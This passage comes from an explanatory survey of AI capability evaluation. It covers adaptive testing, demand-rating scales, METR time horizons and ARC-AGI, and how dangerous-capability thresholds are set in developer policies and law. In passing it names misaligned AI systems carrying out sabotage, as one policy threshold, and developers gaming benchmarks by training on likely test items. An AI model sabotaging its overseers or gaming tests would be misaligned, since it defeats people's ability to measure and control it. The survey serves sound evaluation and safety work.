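They also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which they attribute to clear gaps between models. This is hard to accept because four neighboring models have full-bank abilities of 0.97 or 0.98, and the adaptive test stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. We would expect at least a few neighbors to swap places by chance, so the correlation is better evidence than the perfect ranking.

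### Scores between right and wrong

Summaries and translations usually get a score on a continuous scale instead of being marked right or wrong. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing to such scores. They rescale scores to between 0 and 1, use the IRT curve to predict the average score instead of the chance of success, and assume that scores vary most when that average is 0.5. The main part of the Fisher information is still a²P(1 − P), but P is now the expected score.

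Their method is designed to rank models, so it doesn't measure each one to the same precision. When the order of two neighboring models is still uncertain, it gives another item to one of them, favoring the model that is cheaper to run. It stops when the order of every neighboring pair is established with 95% confidence or the budget runs out, and it reports any pairs that are still uncertain as ties.

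Balkır and colleagues repeatedly calibrated items on 17 models and ranked four others, using five datasets and several scoring methods. With about 2% of the items, the adaptive rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the full-test rankings, so roughly 88% of model pairs were in the same order as in the full test. The same number of random items gave 0.62, or about 81% of pairs. A fixed set of the most discriminating items reached 0.71 and did best in four of the nine comparisons, as many as the adaptive method.

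When the adaptive method was confident about a pair, it was right 99% of the time. But it called 51% of pairs ties, compared with 26% for the full test. An evaluator using it would get a reliable answer for only about half of the pairs.

The strongest evidence for adaptive testing comes from models unlike those in the calibration sample. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on OpenAI, Meta and Google models, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. The adaptive method averaged 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set. The fixed set ranked the models perfectly in five of the nine comparisons but tended to reverse the true order in both TruthfulQA comparisons. These averages are rough because there were only three models to rank.

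The 2% figure leaves out calibration, which requires running many models on every item. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings offset calibration after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. An evaluator who tested a dozen systems a year would need almost six years to reach that point, unless somebody else had already published the results needed for calibration.

### What adaptation cannot repair

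Choosing items by difficulty doesn't correct a faulty difficulty scale. In the anytime test, an agent that reaches level 20 may have faced only complex but easy environments. A calibrated scale can also become outdated as models change. When Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on later ones, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models.

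Adaptive tests with a single ability scale also assume that a system that fails easy items will fail hard ones. A system with one unusual skill may do badly on the first few items and never receive the hard items it could have solved. A full test would record those successes. Li and colleagues recommend controlling how many items come from each subject, but this helps only if the evaluator has already identified the skill as a separate subject.

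Leaked items distort the score more in a short test, because one memorized answer among 41 has more than a hundred times the weight of one among 5,600. If a system has memorized many of the answers, its estimated ability rises, the test gives it harder items, and it may have memorized those too. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could train on the items the method is most likely to choose. Picking at random from the five best items, as ATLAS does, makes the choice less predictable. A secret bank like the one Zheng and colleagues used gives better protection, but testing a model through its developer's servers still sends the questions to the developer.

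An adaptive test is also limited by the hardest questions in its bank. The hardest question in the medical bank has a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25 on the full bank. The adaptive test needed 73 questions to measure o1, compared with 23 for some weaker models. o1 answered 90% of them correctly, but would have answered only about half correctly if the bank had enough questions at its level. The hardest questions would provide almost no information about a much stronger model, so the evaluator would have to write new ones and calibrate them using other test-takers who could solve some of them.

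## Difficulty scales anchored to people

A question written to stretch the strongest model may have no test-takers whose results could calibrate its difficulty. Another way to set the difficulty is to read the question and judge what it demands. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 written rubrics for this, which a language model applies. Hernández-Orallo, who worked on both the C-test and the anytime test, is a coauthor. The method needs no reference machine, but its difficulty levels are anchored to people.

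### Rating what a question demands

Each rubric covers one kind of demand and has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and its volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to finish it. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking. The question of where Sally will look for the marble may rate 4 for modeling other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

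GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. Zhou and colleagues intend a given level to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a question at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based this rule on the knowledge scales, whose levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate school.

They also claim that the scales have a true zero, so level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. The zero makes sense, since a question can require no arithmetic at all. The doubling is harder to interpret, because going from level 1 to level 2 makes success ten times rarer among people, while going from level 2 to level 4 makes it a hundred times rarer.

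To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level than the one being measured. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve falls to 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3. The model's accuracy on those questions was 62%. If the test repeated its 699 level-5 questions 500 times, accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same.

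This works only if the questions within a level stay equally hard. Level 5+ has no upper limit, so replacing its questions with harder ones would lower both a model's success rate there and its estimated ability.

The ratings help explain why a model can do well on one test of mathematical reasoning and badly on another. One small DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question is rated 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the ratings are around 4 and sometimes 5.

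### Predictions on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor estimates its model's chance of success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured how often a question the model solved got a higher estimate than one it failed, where random guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.84 for tasks the predictor had seen in training, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks, but its results fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

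These results are better evidence of prediction outside the test than a correlation between two leaderboards, because they concern individual questions from benchmarks that weren't used to train the predictor. Still, at 0.75 the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. It also needs thousands of the model's answers for training, so it can't make predictions for an untested model.

The questions were also unusually easy to mark, because Zhou and colleagues had dropped about 12% of them where two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. This filtering may partly explain why GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict, at 0.88. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it was also the easiest model for the predictors that didn't use them.

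In *Scales++*, a separate team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used ratings on 16 of the scales to pick a varied 0.25% of the questions on a public leaderboard. They predicted a model's full score from its answers to these questions, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. They needed no earlier results from other models, whereas one comparable method based on IRT used results from 319.

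### Whether ratings can replace test-takers

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that there is less need for a population of test-takers now that language models can apply rubrics cheaply and an AI system can answer thousands of questions. Zhou and colleagues call their values completely independent of other AI systems. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the scales, adds that population statistics can miss an ability altogether if every model of a generation has it or none does, because the ability then explains none of the differences between them. Of two population-based analyses of language models, one found three underlying abilities and the other found only one.

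The claim holds for populations of AI systems. Llama's 4.3 would not change if stronger models came out, whereas an IRT scale may need recalibrating. But the ratings still depend on the people who chose the 18 demands and wrote the rubric levels, and on the model that applies the rubrics. Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on a sample of questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus, at 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well (0.83), and a much smaller Llama model did worse (0.74). However, some of the hardest questions were beyond the human raters' expertise, so agreement with them is weaker evidence that the ratings are right at the top of the scale.

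The rule of thumb that each extra level of difficulty makes success ten times rarer among people also needs human data. Romero and colleagues tested it on questions from the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS, two sets of reasoning tests and a benchmark with human results. None of these sources has a sample of the whole world, so they gave language models each question, its success rate in the sample and descriptions of the sample and of humanity, and asked them to estimate the worldwide success rate.

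| Demand | How many times rarer success becomes per level |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 |

Two extra levels make success about 1,000 times rarer on the volume scale but only 26 times rarer on the knowledge scale. On the comprehension scale, questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. A model with an ability of 4 on every scale would therefore be far more unusual, compared with people, on some scales than on others.

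These corrections depend on how well language models can guess a worldwide success rate. Romero and colleagues checked this by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as younger people. On ICAR, one of the reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the estimates worse. Checking the final step, from the full sample to the whole world, would require testing a worldwide sample.

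In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) keep the earlier method but make a weaker claim about the levels. They use a new set of 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory and social skill, and define levels separately within each one. They were guided "intuitively" by how many people would reach each level, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5. They also respond to the worry that language models are rating the questions used to test language models, arguing that the rating model only applies criteria written by human experts. This is a fair answer about where the criteria come from, but a model can still misjudge the demands of a question it doesn't know how to solve.

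How much this matters depends on how the evaluator uses the ratings. A predictor learns from a model's own results how much harder each level is for that model, so it can be accurate even if the rule about people is wrong. But an evaluator who wants to say that a system reasons at a level only one person in 10,000 reaches still needs a population of people for comparison.

### Measuring tasks by working time

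METR uses a human quantity that is easier to understand: how long a skilled person takes to do the task. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers record people's times on many tasks, fit a curve of the AI model's success rate against those times, and find the time at which success falls to a chosen rate, usually 50%. That time is the model's time horizon. The curve has the same shape as in IRT, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

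P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of completing a four-hour task and reaches an 80% chance only on tasks of about 3.2 hours. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the model to finish two days of work. The horizon is also measured in the time a person needs for a task, not the time the model takes.

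METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, so better models soon outgrew them. Cotra reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, or about threefold growth a year.

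These results come mainly from software tasks, and they don't carry over to all other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes tasks in the update that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

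Working time also conflates length with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise made of ten simple additions, all of which must be right. It takes longer than one addition and is easier to fail, but requires no better arithmetic. Suppose a model completes each six-minute step of a job with 99% reliability and can't correct its mistakes. It has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, which would take a person about seven hours. If its reliability rises to 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, so its horizon doubles even though it can't do any step it couldn't do before.

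That is a gain for anyone who wants to hand long jobs to a model, and time horizons are useful because they capture it. But an evaluator can't tell from them whether a model has become more careful or learned to solve harder problems. The ADeLe Team notes that its volume scale is very similar to METR's measure, and argues that a single dimension explains and predicts much less than many dimensions do. Its 18 scales could help separate the two kinds of progress, though they cover text questions and not the long software projects that METR uses.

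### Chollet's case for a human range of tasks

Rubrics and working times describe difficulty by reference to people. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that people should also determine which tasks count. He considers skill at a task weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one system plays a new game well after ten rounds and another needs ten million, he would call the first more intelligent even if they end up equally good.

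He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, a system's credit for a task is

difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is an average of this over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet defines the terms by program length. Prior knowledge, for instance, is the part of the shortest solution that the system already contains. His full formula is therefore as incomputable as Legg and Hutter's and also depends on a reference machine. In practice, his tests try to hold prior knowledge constant by using puzzles that require only what young children understand, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that others have goals.

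In his view, the tasks have to fall within the human range, because no system is good at everything and human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems are stated in almost the same way. A test that covered all computable problems would mostly measure things that nobody means by intelligence.

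Legg and Hutter, by contrast, accepted that people might score below some learning algorithms on their measure. Chollet would take such a result as a sign that the test contains the wrong tasks. When Q-learning matched the volunteers in the human trial, the trial's designers reacted much as Chollet would.

Chollet's choice has a clear advantage for evaluators because people will use AI systems in a world that people built, which makes human tasks more relevant than randomly generated programs. But a test limited to the human range could miss an ability that people lack, such as finding patterns in data that look like noise to them. Legg and Hutter's set of environments includes such tasks, though a test would have to sample enough of them to detect the ability.

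### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

The latest of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, has much in common with Legg and Hutter's framework. It puts agents into interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, plan and remember (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Unlike the framework, it includes only tasks within a human range. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading AI models scored below 1%.

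By September, that gap had almost disappeared. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a set-up from OpenAI. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on an adapted set-up and 70.3% on the standard one.

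| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In September, switching set-ups added about 37 points, while the newer model added fewer than 8 on the standard set-up. Constantin's title is only half right to credit the high score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test, because the harness would score nothing without a capable model. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's analysis, which found that the model built compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar environments, recording the positions of parts and what each control did.

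As with prompts and tools, which score to use depends on whether the harness counts as part of the agent. In Chollet's terms, any useful information about the test that developers build into a harness is prior knowledge, so the system should get less credit for the same result, but neither percentage includes that adjustment.

Marcus considers the results impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects such models to do best where answers can be checked. METR's judgment tasks, published two months later, fit that expectation.

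### When systems pass the people who anchor the scale

A test limited to tasks that people can solve has a ceiling. ARC Prize reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did better than people on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. Once a system scores 100%, the test can't measure further progress in what the system solves, though evaluators can still compare costs. The designers could write harder environments, but if people couldn't solve them, the test would no longer cover the human range Chollet wanted.

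The rubrics allow levels above 5 in principle, but Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions there. Their best models, including OpenAI's o1, still solved a fair share of level-5 questions, so estimates of ability above 5 are extrapolations. These estimates also depend on an artificial point that Zhou and colleagues add when fitting each curve, which assumes zero success at level 20 and gets half of the total weight. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have come out since it released the first version of the scales in March 2025.

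Extending the scales upward would make them harder to check against people. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a million could solve a level-7 question, so a study would have to test millions of people to find a few who could. At around level 11, fewer than one of the roughly eight billion people alive would be expected to succeed. A rubric could still describe such a level, but the level would no longer correspond to any share of humanity.

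A scale based on working time can extend further, because people can finish very long projects, but those times are hard to measure. A 27-hour task already takes a person more than three working days. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, tasks at the horizon will take almost seven working weeks by late 2027, and few evaluators could pay several experts to do dozens of them. METR already relies on estimated times for many long tasks. If those estimates were all twice the true times, the measured horizon would be twice as long too. Evaluators also can't record a human time for a problem that nobody has solved.

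People can still serve as a standard for measuring models on tasks where they outperform them, such as METR's judgment tasks. But in those tasks, the staff both judged the models' evaluation designs and served as the standard of quality. They might mark a design as useless if it was better than anything they could recognize as good.

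## Whether such scores can set dangerous-capability thresholds

People set capability thresholds so that they can act before a system is able to do serious damage. None of the scales described so far marks the point where a system gains that ability, and most thresholds in use today are defined by a harmful task rather than a position on a scale.

### How developers and laws set thresholds now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the version that took effect in July as current.

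| Threshold | AI systems reach it when they can |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
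| Automated research and development | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers |

Some of the numbers in the policy describe the threat rather than a test result. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars, and a novel weapon that does at least as much damage as COVID-19. It writes that it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a system has crossed a threshold. Only the threshold for automated research has a numerical rule, which concerns the pace of AI progress.

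OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. The levels apply mainly to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also defines its categories by harm, such as large-scale cyberattacks on critical systems.

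In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical level to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Being unable to rule out a capability is different from measuring it and finding it above a threshold.

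Google DeepMind's approach is closer to a numerical threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that defines the capability level at which misuse could occur, then maps that level to a score on a set of tasks. The company applies this approach to misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, adding security and deployment safeguards when a model is capable of causing harm. Because the tasks represent a particular kind of misuse, the score measures capability for that misuse rather than general capability.

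Lawmakers have relied more on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls it the common initial metric for identifying models that need closer evaluation. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so this standard rises as the best models improve. Regulators can also consider other criteria, including benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users.

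*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This vagueness matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, yet, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is unclear what counts as a violation.

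*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to a threat, and be clear enough that experts agree on whether a system has crossed it. In the paper's example, a software developer who works at a power plant or similar facility attacks it from within. A suitable threshold for this threat is the ability to write malicious code that can move through the facility's network undetected by standard security software. If anyone could compute the universal intelligence score, experts could easily agree on whether a system had passed a given value, but it would be difficult to link any value to a threat like this one.

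### A dangerous skill can leave the universal score almost unchanged

The case against using the universal score as a threshold has four steps:

1. An agent's total reward in any environment is between 0 and 1.
2. The score multiplies that reward by 2^(−K), so going from complete failure to complete success in one environment adds at most 2^(−K).
3. Any realistic simulation of a harmful task has a high K.
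4. An agent can therefore gain a dangerous skill while its score stays almost the same.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from Legg and Hutter's definition. If K is 100 bits, which is far too few for a realistic task, the largest possible gain is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Step 3 is harder to establish because nobody can compute K, and a long program for a task doesn't prove that no short one exists. But a realistic computer network contains many arbitrary details, such as version numbers, passwords and configuration mistakes, and most of these can't be compressed much. The simulated machines also need at least one programming language, and even early interpreters took up tens of thousands of bits. K is therefore probably at least in the thousands on any ordinary reference machine.

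The environments where a skill applies can have very little combined weight, even if there are many of them. A system that can break into one network can probably break into many similar ones, and their weights add up. But suppose the shortest programs for all these networks begin with the same 10,000 bits, which simulate the software that the networks share. On a reference machine where no complete program is the beginning of another, all programs that start with those bits have a combined weight of at most 2^(−10,000), however many variants there are.

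An evaluator could avoid step 3 by choosing a reference machine that gives the simulated network a very short program, as Hibbard did with chess. The score would then depend mostly on that one task, and testing the task directly could provide the same information.

For example, two systems, F and G, might earn the same rewards in all but two environments. The K of 40 for breaking into a network is invented and unrealistically low.

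| Environment | K | Weight | F's reward | G's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the same button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 plus about 6 trillionths |
| Breaking into a network | 40 | About 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.9 | 0.1 |

F's lead at breaking into the network adds about 7 × 10⁻¹³ to its score. G gains exactly the same amount from its tiny lead at pressing a button. The two scores are equal, so any cut-off flags both systems or neither, although only F can reliably break in.

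An estimate from sampled environments would be even less sensitive. A test of 10,000 randomly drawn programs, like the one Legg and Veness ran, has about a one in 110 million chance of including a particular 40-bit program. If rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, an evaluator would need about 10²³ programs to reduce the standard error to the size of F's advantage.

### A continuum without a cut-off

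Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use the Legg-Hutter score in *From AGI to ASI* to think about systems beyond human level. They treat intelligence as a continuum on this score, with AIXI at the top, and argue that they therefore don't need to define precisely which scores correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

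Instead, they describe AGI and ASI by comparison with people. An AGI performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the technology because better tools make people harder to outperform, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. They say their use of the score is "not literal" and do not calculate it for any system.

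This is a sensible use of the score for discussing the long-term direction of AI, but it doesn't give regulators a number. Genewein and colleagues also make two points that count against using the score to set thresholds. First, they explain that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the trained model. But developers release trained models, and the same method can produce a model with or without detailed knowledge of pathogens, depending on the training data. Second, Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to be well above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Such a system could become dangerous in one area while its general level was still modest.

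They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI, but giving those tasks less weight would not. An evaluator could also give more weight to harmful tasks, but would then have to list them, as developers already do.

### General scores as a trigger for closer tests

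F and G are artificial because real systems rarely gain one skill in isolation. A model that gets better at breaking into networks usually gets better at programming, planning and reading documentation too. If abilities tend to rise together, evaluators could use a general score to decide when to run more expensive tests of specific dangers, even if the score couldn't predict the results.

Regulators already use training compute to set thresholds, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about a ninth of that in two years and fall below the AI Act's limit. A threshold based on a capability score would still cover the newer model. However, a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while a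 score requires a model to test.

The case for a general trigger depends on how well general scores predict dangerous abilities. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, provide some evidence on this in biology and chemistry. They gave 3,773 multiple-choice questions to twelve commercial language models from four families, released over 41 months. Most cover ordinary science, and 304 cover specific hazards. The models' accuracy on the full set had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their accuracy on the hazard questions.

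The two rankings weren't identical. GPT-5.5 led on the full set and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the hazard questions, although its lead was only 1.3 points, less than the standard error of 2.6. Kimi-K3 fell from second to fourth. The 0.93 may overstate how well a general score would predict knowledge of hazards, because the hazard questions are part of the full set, all the questions have the same format, and 265 of the 304 are about chemistry. The result suggests that broad scientific knowledge predicts knowledge of hazards, but it doesn't show that either predicts success in a laboratory.

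A threshold based on general scores needs a safety margin even with a correlation of 0.93. If the ordinary correlation were also that high, the standard deviation of hazard knowledge among systems with the same general score would still be about 37% of that among all systems. To catch nearly all systems above a dangerous level of knowledge, an evaluator would have to set the trigger about 0.7 standard deviations lower than the average relationship suggests. Some safe systems would then undergo extra tests, a minor drawback compared with missing a dangerous one.

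The evidence is thinner for cyberattacks. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose cybersecurity abilities alarmed many people. General and cyber abilities evidently rose together in this case, but one model can't show how often they do. For AI research, the closest evidence is Ho and colleagues' finding that their general scale predicted METR's time horizons well, but those horizons mostly measure software work.

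The clearest exceptions are specialized systems. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman in a single domain. A system trained only to design toxins could be dangerous and still get a very low general score, just as Deep Blue gets a low universal intelligence score despite its skill at chess. Regulators would need another way to identify these systems, for example by their purpose or training data.

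All this evidence concerns scores from questions and tasks that people wrote. Before using the universal intelligence score as a trigger, evaluators would have to show that an estimate of it rises with dangerous abilities. Hernández-Orallo's test is the nearest candidate because its scores broadly agree with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but nobody has compared it with tests of dangerous abilities.

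### A threshold on the pace of progress

Anthropic already uses a general capability index in one of its threshold decisions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports its safety tests, includes the model's position on the index in the assessment of AI research ability. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research is reached if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" doubles in speed and automation is a plausible and substantial cause.

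Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, which gives a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a developer that achieved this in one year would have doubled the rate.

This rule avoids one weakness of calibrated scales, because changing an IRT scale's arbitrary zero or unit does not affect the ratio of two rates. If an index used to rise by 5 points a year and now rises by 10, the rate of progress has doubled whatever the units. But stretching one part of the scale more than another does change the ratio. The 81-fold gain is twice the 9-fold baseline on a logarithmic scale, but nine times the baseline if one divides 81 by 9. IRT uses log odds, which is a reasonable choice, but nothing guarantees that equal steps on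 that scale take equal amounts of research.

The rule is also clearly connected to a threat, since Anthropic points out that faster AI progress could make the dangers in its other thresholds develop very quickly. A general index is a sensible measure of this threat because the danger comes from general progress, but it would be much less suitable for deciding whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

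Even so, experts have struggled to agree on whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is right at the threshold, and the interval extends well above and below it.

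METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) judged from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it.

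On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing with financial regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the doubling can be either observed or expected. This is reasonable, because by the time a benchmark trend shows that research has sped up, much of the faster research has already happened. But it also means that a company can use a forecast to conclude that it has met the threshold before any score shows that it has.

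Outsiders can't easily check the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The rule also requires judging what caused faster progress, because hiring more staff or buying more computers can speed it up too. A higher index score doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

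Developers may come to rely more on general indices as their specific tests saturate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture improvements in its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the unreleased Model 2 showed a gain of roughly 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars, before completing the full set of tests. METR (2026) used scores from 212 benchmarks to assess the research abilities of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, but combined them with a questionnaire, an interview with Anthropic staff and a few tests of its own.

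### Placing a threshold on a calibrated scale

An evaluator can also use a calibrated scale to set a threshold for one specific task. Suppose a regulator wants stronger safeguards once a system has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task. If the task's discrimination is 1, the IRT formula gives

θ − b = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2

so the threshold is an ability 2.2 units below the task's difficulty. A system measured exactly at that point may really be a little above or below it:

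| Error | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Ability is wrong by 0.4 | 7% or 14% |
| Ability minus difficulty is wrong by 1.1 | 4% or 25% |

A standard error of 0.4 is realistic for a short test. The last row applies if the task's difficulty is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 1.1. Uncertainty about difficulty is likely to be the larger problem because the most dangerous tasks are often ones that no system has solved, and results alone put no upper limit on how hard an unsolved task is. An evaluator can use a harmless substitute task, but must then assume that it is as hard as the real one.

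The result also depends on discrimination. If discrimination is 2 instead of 1, a system with a 10% chance of success has an ability only 1.1 units below the task's difficulty, and an error of 0.4 in its estimated ability changes the predicted chance to 5% or 20%.

A regulator could allow for measurement error by acting earlier. If a task's difficulty is known and measured ability has a standard error of 0.4, a system's measured ability must be at least 2.9 units below the difficulty for the regulator to be 95% confident that its chance of success is below 10%. A system at that limit has an estimated chance of about 5%. A margin for future progress is harder to set. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but by October 2024 the company had found that its methods couldn't give confident predictions about such a buffer (Anthropic,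 2026).

A 10% chance of success per attempt may be more dangerous than it sounds. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is about 52% if the chance per attempt is 7%, and about 78% if it is 14%. These calculations don't apply if the system fails the same way every time, or if one failed attempt alerts the target.

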